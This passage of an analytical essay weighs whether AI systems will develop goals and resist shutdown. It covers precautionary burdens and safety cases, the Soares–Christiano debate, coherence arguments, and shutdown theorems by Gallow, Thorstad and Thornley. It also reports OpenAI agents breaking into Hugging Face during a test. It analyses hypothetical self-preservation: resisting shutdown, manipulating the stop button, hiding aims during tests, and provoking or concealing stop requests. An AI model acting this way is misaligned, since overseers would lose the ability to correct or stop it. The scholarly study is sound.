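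Cowen's article may contain a better argument than the ones Alexander considers. Cowen says it was good on the whole that people went ahead with fire, although fire kills people. We could read this as a claim about C₁, that a society which waits until it can foresee the results of a new technology gives up nearly all the benefits of technology. Large losses from delay raise the threshold for acting, and someone can believe the losses are large without thinking that AI is safe. But they would still have to estimate both the losses and the danger, and Alexander complains that Cowen gives no figure for the danger.

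### How institutions assign the burden

Regulators can't work out a new threshold for every invention, so they often decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. The best-known rule of this kind is the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, written by a group of scientists and campaigners, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity rather than on the public.

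Under the opposite principle, people may go ahead with something new unless someone makes a strong case that it will do serious harm. The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls this "permissionless innovation". Most software has reached the public this way.

The choice between these principles can decide a case even when nobody disputes the science. In 1989, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos, a known carcinogen. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not adequately shown that a milder rule would be insufficient. In the European Union, by contrast, a company must register a chemical and supply safety data before selling more than a small amount of it.

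Neither principle suits every case. It makes sense to require proof of safety for a nuclear reactor, but not for a new card game, which can do little harm and which its makers can withdraw. The strict form of the precautionary principle also has a problem when the precaution is itself dangerous. Delaying a vaccine may lead to deaths, and so may approving it too soon, so a rule against every unproven risk would forbid both. Using the formula at least makes people consider the harm from each choice.

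It also matters who bears the losses, because a developer bears most of the loss from a delay, while much of the damage from a dangerous system would fall on other people. Suppose that the laboratory loses 1 unit by fitting the switch, and that it would bear only 9 of the 99 units of loss from a dangerous system. Its own threshold is then 10%, although the threshold for everyone together is 1%. An honest laboratory that put the probability of resistance at 1.7% would leave the switch out. This is a good reason for someone outside the laboratory to decide what it must show. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that waits may fall behind one that doesn't. According to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI made this argument when it proposed that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards at each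 of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal did not specify those thresholds.

### Safety cases

Several industries put the practical burden of proof on the operator by asking for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began to require one for every offshore oil and gas installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify what could go wrong and explain why its precautions are good enough, and the inspector doesn't have to prove that an accident will happen.

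*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI systems. Under its proposal, developers should be able to explain why neither training nor releasing a system poses an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy included a similar commitment about goals. As quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, the company promised to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026.

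OpenAI moved in this direction after July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that in August OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the new urgency mainly to the break-in and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI paused without waiting to settle the debatable question of whether the break-in was a sign of autonomous goals.

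On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation may fall short of a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in AI models in complex ways, making it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

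卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review is meant to work. The team that wants to train a model writes the safety case. Another employee then writes a dissenting report on flaws in the case, and the team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

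In Wigmore's terms, the training team bears the risk of non-persuasion, since one unconvinced reviewer can stop it. But the reviewers work for the company that wants the model, and they decide for themselves how much doubt is too much. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was unsure whether even the full set of guidelines would be enough, though he thought they would be "miles ahead of where we are today". OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October with additional safeguards. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

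### Owing evidence without proof of goals

A developer can owe evidence of safety even if nobody has shown that its system has goals. Some laws already work this way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company assesses and reduces risks under Californian and European rules. Those rules cover "frontier models" and "general-purpose models with systemic risk", and a model can fall into either class even if nobody has shown that it has goals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that many companies' own policies similarly set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards aren't good enough for the risks.

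The developer can also provide the evidence without settling the question of goals. The head of the laboratory could show that her system runs on machines with no connection to the outside, that it has no way to copy itself, and that the separate switch cuts the power whatever the software does. This case would be just as good whether or not the system had goals, provided it couldn't get around the barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes much the same approach to training. Because the company can't yet fully rely on its models being aligned, it depends heavily on isolating them. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

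Alternatively, the head could try to show that the system has no tendency to resist. How much testing she needs depends on the prior, which the threshold formula doesn't include. Suppose that a system inclined to resist would do so in one shutdown test out of ten, independently each time, and that a system without this inclination would always stop. The doubter, starting from 5%, would need to see 16 shutdowns without resistance to get below the 1% threshold, and the predictor, starting from 50%, would need 44. A regulator who wants to satisfy both can ask for 44. But if the system might behave well only when it recognises a test, no number of such tests will be enough, and the head will have to rely on the barriers.

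The laboratory's duty to run these tests doesn't make the predictor any more likely to be right. He can't cite a demand for 44 shutdowns as evidence that the system will resist being shut down.

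## Whether solving long tasks requires wanting something

The predictor's strongest argument that the laboratory's system will have goals starts from the observation that nobody can reliably finish a long project if every setback sends them off to do something else. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this argument in 2023. Some people were then pointing out that language models had become impressive without seeming to want anything, and were asking when those who had expected goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large new engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He thought that their lack of wants and their trouble with long tasks were "more-or-less the same fact", and that the two would disappear together.

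Soares used "wanting" in what he calls the behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and Soares grants that even a chess program has a little of it, because it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent plays.

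Suppose a dataset turns out to be corrupt in the first week of the month-long project, a server fails in the second, and a result in the third contradicts the hypothesis behind the rest of the work. A system may finish if it deals with each problem and returns to the original question, but not if it drifts off to another question each time. So any system that reliably finishes such projects wants the result, in the behaviourist sense. Soares says this seems almost tautological to him, and that AI succeeding at long tasks without showing more wants would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising.

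He also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the system's target need not be the one its developers trained it on. Just as evolution gave people wants that now lead them to use birth control, training a system to do research might leave it pursuing a mix of things that merely went along with good research during training. By then it would be very good at removing obstacles, which would include anyone who tried to shut it down.

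### Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system may be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X in the sense that matters for AI risk. He would test this by asking the same system about Y. If it helps with Y just as readily, it is good at working out which actions lead to which outcomes, and its target came from the question. If it still steers towards X, it wants X.

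Suppose a laboratory has two AI systems that do equally well on a month-long search for a malaria drug. The laboratory's head then assigns both to tuberculosis. One works as hard on tuberculosis as it did on malaria, while the other keeps diverting computing time to malaria. Only the second has an autonomous goal, but nobody could have told them apart by their results on the first project.

Christiano accused Soares of using "want" in two senses. If a system wants things only in the sense that it finds good strategies for whatever someone prompts it to achieve, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. But the usual arguments for danger assume that people can't control or test what an AI wants. He called it a "sleight of hand" to show that a system persists in its task and then conclude that it will undermine tests and safety measures.

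He also thought Soares was dismissing evidence. AI systems were already managing longer and longer tasks, so their apparent lack of wants should count against the people who had expected otherwise. He asked for an example of a task that AI could not do until it wanted things. He worried that Soares would name something like going to the moon, and would still be writing such posts when AI had made research ten times faster. He didn't think foreshadowing was a good example, because a writer can decide on the ending first and then plant hints of it.

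Christiano expects more powerful AI to be more likely to want things. He thinks a system that earns high rewards in many contexts is particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that reliably accompanied reward during training. That would be an autonomous goal, but he expects it to come from training and general competence rather than from the length of the tasks. Someone who accepts his view therefore has to study how developers reward their systems, and can start with existing ones.

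### Asking for one step at a time

A participant in the discussion defended Soares with one of his older arguments, that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a complete plan in advance. Even a chess program can't list all its moves before the game starts. A plan for a series of biological experiments would need a branch for every possible sequence of results, so twelve experiments with ten possible results each would require a trillion branches. A surprising result may also require a new theory, so the planner would have to invent theories to explain results that never happen.

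Something therefore has to keep thinking as the results come in. Soares concludes that people must make sure this thinker has the right aims, even if they call it an "oracle" that only answers questions.

He is right that long projects need continual thought, but a critic replied that people could ask the oracle at each step which action would now be best. Asking repeatedly doesn't obviously give the oracle a want that it lacked the first time. The critic imagined an AI that works towards an objective for six months while a person rates each hour of its work by how well it seems to serve the objective. Training on these ratings might lead the AI to want a good rating for the next hour rather than the result in six months. The critic admitted that such a system might perform worse than one trained on final results, though training on final results is also very expensive.

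The disagreement is partly about which system would want something. A model that only answers questions, like the predictor in Scientist AI, can sit inside a larger program that pursues an objective. People wrote the part of the program that specifies the objective, so they can read and change it. The critic thought this was roughly true of language-model agents in 2023, but said it would stop being true if most of an agent's skill came from heavy reinforcement learning. Another participant expected the gains from such training to be too tempting to pass up.

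### Persistence within a task and goals across tasks

A chess program gets past every defence its opponent tries, but it does nothing if the opponent tips over the board. One commenter used this example to pose a dilemma to Soares. Either the program wants to win, in which case wanting can be harmless, or it doesn't, in which case a system can plan far ahead without wanting anything. Soares can answer that the program's wants extend only to the board, and that a system which deals with obstacles in the real world will have wants that reach further. That is fair, but that system's wants could still end when its project does.

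His claim about long tasks can therefore mean two things. On the narrow reading, a system that reliably finishes long tasks will persist within each task. This is nearly true by definition, so the predictor hardly needs evidence for it, but the doubter learns almost nothing from it. On the broad reading, the system will have autonomous goals that it carries from one task to another. This prediction could be wrong. A system that completed month-long projects on any subject people chose, and dropped each one when told to, would be evidence against the broad reading but consistent with the narrow one.

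One defender of Soares in effect chose the narrow reading. He said the claim linked long tasks with wanting, not with "hidden uncontrollable wanting", and that people should agree on that link before discussing whether they could see and control what the AI wants. This order is sensible, but the argument from long tasks covers only the first step, and the predictions people draw from it often need more than that step.

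| Prediction about the laboratory's system | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| It will work around a server crash to finish its project | It persists within the task |
| It will treat an order to stop the project as an obstacle | It persists within the task, and its aim does not include obeying such orders |
| It will keep working on the old project after the head assigns a new one | It has an autonomous goal |
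| Nobody will be able to redirect it with a new prompt | It has an autonomous goal that outweighs the prompt |
| It will hide its aims during a test | It has a goal that reaches beyond the test, and it can recognise a test |

The narrow reading does not establish that the system will resist an order to stop. A good research assistant, for example, keeps working when equipment breaks but still goes home when the person in charge closes the building.

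One commenter tried to turn the dispute into a bet. The commenter expected AI to manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without general goals that carry over between situations. As a first step, the commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that raters would prefer at least half the time to a random one from an American bookshop. Another participant replied that this left out the disputed question of whether the AI would still be as much of a tool as GPT-4. A third thought that defining "tool-like" was almost the whole disagreement and would require substantial scientific progress. That seems too pessimistic, because people can already run a rough test based on Christiano's question about Y without settling the definition.

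### Money pumps

Ngo mentioned that some people hope to use theorems about coherent preferences to show that intelligent agents will tend to have large-scale goals. These "coherence arguments" start from the idea that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader offers it C, then B, then A. The agent accepts each swap and ends up with A again, having lost $3.

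| Trade | Agent gives | Agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and 1 | C | 1 |
| 2 | C and 1 | B | 2 |
| 3 | B and 1 | A | 3 |

The agent has A again and is 3 poorer. The trader can repeat this for as long as the agent has money, which is why philosophers call it a money pump. He couldn't do it to an agent that ranked the three options in a consistent order.

The argument goes on to choices under risk, where the usual theory is expected utility. To calculate it, we give each outcome a number, called its utility, multiply each number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. An even chance of 10 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility would take it over a certain 4. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet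 four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when someone mixes both options with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

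People who use coherence arguments say that advanced AI will not let anyone exploit it, so it will maximise expected utility. They then expect it to have goals, seek resources and resist attempts to change it.

### What consistent preferences leave open

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that consistent preferences need not involve goals in any ordinary sense. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action. For any system that always does the same thing after the same history, we can define a utility function as follows:

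U(h, a) = 1 if the system does a after h, and 0 otherwise

We can define a utility function that gives the highest possible utility to whatever a system does at every step. Under such a function, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of expected utility, although nobody would say that it has a goal. An agent that trades A away and then pays 3 to get it back is also a perfect maximiser if it values the swapping. Similarly, people pay to ride a carousel that leaves them where they started, and nobody thinks this is a mistake.

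In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez reduces Shah's objection to two premises: every behaviour maximises some utility function, and not every behaviour is goal-directed. He calls the argument technically sound but thinks Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Shah regards the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a compact way to describe choices. With 100 possible outcomes, listing an agent's preference between every pair would take 4,950 entries. If the agent meets the theorem's conditions, 100 utilities are enough, and they also determine its preferences among gambles over those outcomes. But the theorem puts no limit on what those 100 numbers are. Shah adds that in a world without uncertainty, the theorem would require little more than transitivity, and that it would be very odd if we could infer that an AI will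 take over the world just from knowing that it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

A defender of coherence arguments, writing after the break-in at Hugging Face, replied that nobody should expect a trained system to value going round in circles. Reinforcement learning that grades later results will penalise a strategy that wastes resources, just as natural selection penalises a wasteful animal. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to avoid the money pump. But another participant observed that it adds the premise that the system cares about outcomes. High competence may well make such a system seek power, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this of a system that doesn't care about outcomes.

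Shah and the participant who made this point both reject the theorem as proof that AI will have goals. The participant still had a "very strong default expectation" that powerful AI would care almost exclusively about outcomes, partly because developers already train for them, and Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed agents. Without the theorem, the evidence that AI will have goals has to come from how people train and use it.

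### Options that an agent cannot compare

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes an earlier step in the argument. Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy. A strategy is "dominated" if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, also often cited, is about them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro, who he thinks overlooked completeness.

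He explains completeness by distinguishing indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever one gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If she valued them equally, the dollar would decide it. She has a preferential gap, so nobody can describe her as maximising expected utility.

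A trader might still try to exploit her. She starts with the egg and a dollar, and he offers to swap them for the album. She has no preference, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg for the album, and she may accept again, which leaves her with the egg but not the dollar. Thornley points out that she can prevent this with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley shows that the policy protects an agent from every money pump of this kind, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

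In the comments, Shah thought Thornley was using "coherence theorem" in a strange way, and offered a small theorem in reply. Suppose an agent has a price for every move between possible worlds and never loses money on a round trip. If it would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, then it will go from the third back to the first only if someone pays it, because otherwise it would lose money on the round trip. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than requiring the agent to maximise expected utility. Shah acknowledged that the theorem also assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every move has no gaps in its preferences.

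They agreed that coherence theorems alone can't show that AI is dangerous, because that also takes an argument that AI will be goal-directed. But Thornley's objection doesn't show that AI will lack goals either, since the woman who can't choose between the egg and the album has many.

### A force of unknown strength

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts defended a more modest conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argued against Shah that coherence arguments give some reason to expect a push towards goals. An agent that notices it is losing things it cares about has a reason to change itself, and the changes may make it pursue certain outcomes more consistently.

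The pressure on an agent to make its preferences consistent might be weak, or might not lead where people expect. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace imagines an agent that ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices an inconsistency involving oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. But it still ranks apples above bananas, bananas above pears, and pears above apples, so a trader can still take its money. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but doesn't know.

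She also points out that how fast a given system would become more coherent is an empirical question, and so is how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster. Someone who expects coherence to produce dangerous goals by a certain date needs an estimate of both.

### Learning by acting

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, give a different reason to connect intelligence with agency in *Agency in Humans and AI*, which they updated in July 2026. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a different degree:

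- representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it
- having or acquiring goals, and using its resources to pursue them
- estimating the value of possible actions
- choosing and starting an action
- planning over time and monitoring itself
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less without outside control

A sponge larva scores low on most of them. It can't plan, but it can swim towards the light, dodge some threats and find a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts when the floor gets dusty also counts as a simple agent, but AlphaFold is not usually considered one because it only makes predictions. So Chai and Railton allow that a system can be very capable in one field without being an agent.

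Chai and Railton think that agency drove the growth of intelligence because every action is also an experiment. When an action doesn't turn out as expected, the agent can learn from the difference, and better learning then makes better action possible. They see AlphaZero as an example of how learning, agency and autonomy can strengthen each other. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself and, according to its developers, improved as they removed human input.

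The example supports a link between capability and freedom to choose the means, but AlphaZero could not choose its goal. It invented new ways to win, while the rules of chess determined what counted as winning. A system can therefore score high on nearly all seven capacities and still take its goals from someone else. Chai and Railton say this is mostly how present AI agents work. A passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, and an engineer gives a coding agent its task.

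They add that an agent's goals need not come from outside. Humans and other animals change their final goals as well as their plans, and an agent with fewer fixed responses can adapt better when circumstances change. This part of their account best supports the broad reading of Soares's claim. But animals have to set their own goals because nobody else will, whereas an AI system usually has a user who can give it a new goal when circumstances change, and who may well prefer to keep doing so. AlphaZero does not show whether systems that choose their own goals would learn much faster than systems that take them from people, so experiments are needed to find out.

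### The market for agents

A simpler reason companies build agents is that people will pay for them. A self-driving taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn, and it can't stop to consult anyone when a child runs into the road. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing agents. Chai and Railton also describe agents that work with software, such as coding agents, as among the most commercially mature. In 2023, Soares could treat large engineering projects as beyond AI, but companies now sell agents for software engineering and research.

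Grace argues that a system without goals might do almost as much of the thinking as a goal-directed one, but a person would still have to look at the objective, decide what to do about it and ask the system for each piece. A goal-directed system does this work for the customer too. One participant in the discussion of Soares's argument thought it was therefore less important whether long tasks require wanting something. Even if a system could do them without wanting anything, the participant argued, people would quickly turn it into an agent, because agents are useful and not very hard to build.

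That is a good argument that capability comes with some kind of agency by default, and the mere possibility of Drexler's responsive agency does not refute it. But Grace objects that the goal-directedness customers will pay for may not be the dangerous kind. She says the usual arguments for danger concern agents that maximise a utility function and therefore have a reason to control anything that could affect the outcome. Perfect maximisation takes too much computation for any real system. She calls real systems that push towards goals "pseudo-agents". They range from a thermostat to a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

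A company would want something between these two. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of "if this, then do that" rules. It would reliably tidy the house without looking for strange new ways to do it, and it would have no tendency to become more single-minded. She also imagines an AI that makes strategic plans to increase Walmart's profits, but behaves like a person doing that job and never considers manipulating everybody's brains. If maximisers tend to cause trouble for their users, customers have a reason to avoid them. She notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules over people who try to help the company in unexpected ways.

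Her robot example is less convincing for the kind of work Soares had in mind. A list of rules can cover an ordinary house, but nobody could write one in advance for a month of research, for the same reason that nobody could write out the full plan. Long tasks will favour systems that find new solutions. The Walmart example is better, because it allows for new solutions within the limits of a role, and people do difficult work within such limits all the time. The predictor still has some reason to worry, though, since Grace herself thinks humans are enough like maximisers to be alarming.

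Customers will also restrain an agent mainly where its behaviour harms them. A restaurant-booking agent that reserves tables at ten places and cancels nine of them serves its user very well but annoys everyone else. Grace therefore expects the market to produce more agency than would be best for society, though not necessarily a great deal of it. She wrote in 2022 that she didn't know what kind of system machine learning most naturally produces, but she guessed it was closer to the robot with its rules, at least for the systems of that time. Training that rewards results could push systems towards caring about outcomes, whether or not customers asked for that.

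Customers who pay for a persistent agent want it to persist only in the tasks they assign. A shopkeeper who uses an agent to manage his stock doesn't want it to keep ordering soap after he has sold the shop. If developers build one that does, it will probably be because of something in the training that neither they nor the shopkeeper intended.

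## Whether having goals brings self-preservation

Even if the predictor is right that the laboratory's system has goals of its own, he still has to show that it will mind being switched off. His usual argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that a system will probably achieve its goals better if it is still running, whatever those goals are.

### From useful to likely

Bostrom applies the thesis to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the argument into steps:

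1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent would be more likely to achieve its goal if it survived.
2. Agents with a wide range of goals are therefore likely to try to survive.
3. Avoiding shutdown is part of surviving, so they are likely to avoid shutdown.

This yields self-regard only as a means to the system's goals, and that self-regard may not be tied to any particular machine. Bostrom points out that a software agent can copy itself, so it may care little about any one copy. The laboratory's system might let someone wipe its computer if another copy was continuing the project. It would have more reason to object to retraining that left every copy running but gave them all a different aim. Bostrom therefore thinks keeping its final goals is in a sense more fundamental to such an agent than survival.

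The argument also applies only to a system that acts on final goals. A model could explain very well how an AI might avoid being switched off without taking any of those steps itself.

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to the move from the first step to the second. A billion dollars would help him with most of what he wants, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time and he might well fail. A robot whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop along the way and gather resources or improve its own mind. To predict what an agent will pursue, we have to know what it would give up or risk by pursuing it.

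Some people have told Gallow that these drawbacks would be very small for a superintelligence. He replies that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about its desires. His reply is a good one about gathering resources, which takes effort that could go into something else. It is less convincing about shutdown, because a system can sometimes avoid shutdown just by ignoring an instruction and carrying on with its work.

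### Goals drawn at random

Gallow then asks what a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, would do if we knew nothing about her desires. He gives each possible outcome a random value, independent of the others, with no outcome favoured in advance. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected results, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. So if her only choice were whether to allow or prevent a shutdown, the odds would be even.

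He does find some biases in more complicated choices. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. If an act leads to outcome i with probability pᵢ, and the values follow a bell curve, then the spread of the act's possible expected utilities is proportional to

√(Σ pᵢ²)

The spread is 1 for an act with a certain result. It is 0.5 for an act with four equally likely results, because good and bad results tend to average out. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be either the best or the worst available.

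In many simple cases, she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can either keep them and choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will certainly lead her to choose A. There are three possible outcomes, and she will change her desires only if she likes the outcome of the change best. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, she has a two-in-three chance of keeping her desires.

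Sia is also biased towards acts that leave her with more choices later. Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival and illustrates the difference with Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round, which has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Since playing opens up many more possible plans, she will usually play if her desires are random.

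The example works because the safe option keeps Sia alive but leaves her no further choices, whereas shutdown usually ends both her existence and her choices. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on lets her pick from ten others, and the values of all eleven come from the same distribution. She will accept shutdown only if its outcome is better than the other ten, and the chance of that is 1 in 11. So Gallow's own result gives the predictor some support in the case that matters most to him.

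The bias towards predictable results may have the opposite effect, because the outcome of a fight with the laboratory would be hard to predict. When a reader of an early draft described a decision in which Sia could seek power, Gallow said he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger. Another reader complained that none of his examples resembled the actions on Bostrom's list. Gallow answered that he wanted to prove things about every decision, not about particular ones. But because the two biases can conflict, his general results don't settle what Sia would do about a particular off switch.

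Gallow also accepts that training for a task may make a desire to perform that task more likely than other desires. He sets this aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. Real training would change the odds, but his results don't determine in which direction.

### What compliance is worth

Thorstad has a different objection to the first step. Survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but the agent may have several, and some of them may favour stopping. A system that wants to finish its research and to respect people's wishes has a reason to keep running and a reason to obey an instruction to stop. We can't tell which it will do without knowing how much weight it gives each goal.

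Suppose that finishing the month-long project is worth 10 to the laboratory's system. It has a 0.9 chance of finishing if it avoids shutdown and a 0.2 chance if it complies, since the head might switch it on again. Let c be the value that it places on compliance. The expected values are

- avoiding shutdown: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- complying: 0.2 × 10 + c = 2 + c

The system complies if c is greater than 7.

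The system's training and design determine c, not its intelligence or the fact that it has a goal. In particular, c depends on whether developers rewarded the system for stopping when told as well as for finishing projects.

The laboratory can also change the other numbers. If it promises to give the saved work to another copy, and the system believes this, the chance of finishing after a shutdown might rise from 0.2 to 0.85, and the system would comply if c were greater than 0.5. But if the odds stayed at their original values and a later project were worth 100, c would have to exceed 70. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the law of interrupting AI agents, cites a proposal by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon that the difference should be "infinitely larger" than the value of any task, which would in effect make obedience an absolute rule.

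It also matters whether the system gets a bonus for complying or a penalty for resisting. The table gives the expected value of each situation, assuming the system has a 0.9 chance of finishing its task if nobody asks it to stop.

| How the system values compliance | Nobody asks it to stop | Somebody asks and it complies | Somebody asks and it resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| It places no value on compliance | 9 | 2 | 9 |
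| It gets a bonus of 8 for complying | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| It pays a penalty of 8 for resisting | 9 | 2 | 1 |

With the bonus, the system obeys a request to stop but gains from being asked, so it has a reason to provoke the request, perhaps by printing something alarming. With the penalty, it also obeys, but it has a reason to prevent the request by hiding whatever might worry the staff. A bonus of exactly 7 would remove both incentives, but the right figure would change with every project.

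### Thornley's shutdown theorem

Thornley, who also disputed the coherence theorems, proved a general result about this problem in 2024. As Thorstad restates it, an agent knows that somebody may press its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to make a press less likely, or try to press it itself. Thornley makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
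- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of a result that it likes better.
- It doesn't care if probability shifts between results that it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what happens as a result.

According to the theorem, such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to press it if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. Suppose staying on is worth 9 to the agent and shutdown is worth 2, and the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it interferes. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5.5 and interfering is worth 8.3, so the agent would interfere even if doing so reduced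 its payoff by any amount less than 2.8.

*The Law of Stop* reports that Thornley's results also show a conflict between safety and usefulness. An agent is more useful if it can tell good options from slightly better ones and is patient enough to work for distant results, but these qualities can also give it a stronger reason to manipulate the shutdown button.

The six assumptions don't require the agent to have a preference between every pair of options. So an agent could avoid the theorem's conclusion by having no preference between a shorter life and a longer one, just as the woman in Thornley's earlier example had no preference between the egg and the album. It could still prefer to do well within whatever time it had.

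Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained small agents of this kind. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could lengthen the game by stepping on a button that delayed shutdown. They learned to choose between short and long games almost at random, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. This is good evidence that an agent can pursue a goal without seeking more time to pursue it, at least in a simple grid.

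Thorstad thinks the method reduces performance too much. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, such an agent would still choose between them at random and collect about 50 coins on average. Developers would often want their system to choose the longer project when that project would do more good, so they may decide not to use the method.

### What a request changes

In reply to Thornley, Thorstad describes walking his dog, which picks up something disgusting and wants to eat it but drops it when told to. Thorstad calls the dog's wish to eat it an unconditional preference, and its willingness to drop it a preference conditional on being asked. Thornley's theorem is about whether an agent would rather be on or off. An agent that would rather be on would not necessarily rather stay on after someone has asked it to stop.

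An agent can also learn from a shutdown request, since people often make one because they expect harm. Suppose the laboratory's system places no value on compliance, but learns from the request that carrying on has a 10% chance of causing a loss worth 100 to it. The value of carrying on falls from 9 to −1, while stopping is still worth 2, so the system will stop. Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about people's wishes would violate Thornley's last assumption, because it would mind having manipulated the button after somebody asked it to shut down.

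Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents either to dislike manipulating the shutdown button or to always do what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent can be far from perfectly obedient and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe, just as his dog often disobeys him but will not eat him.

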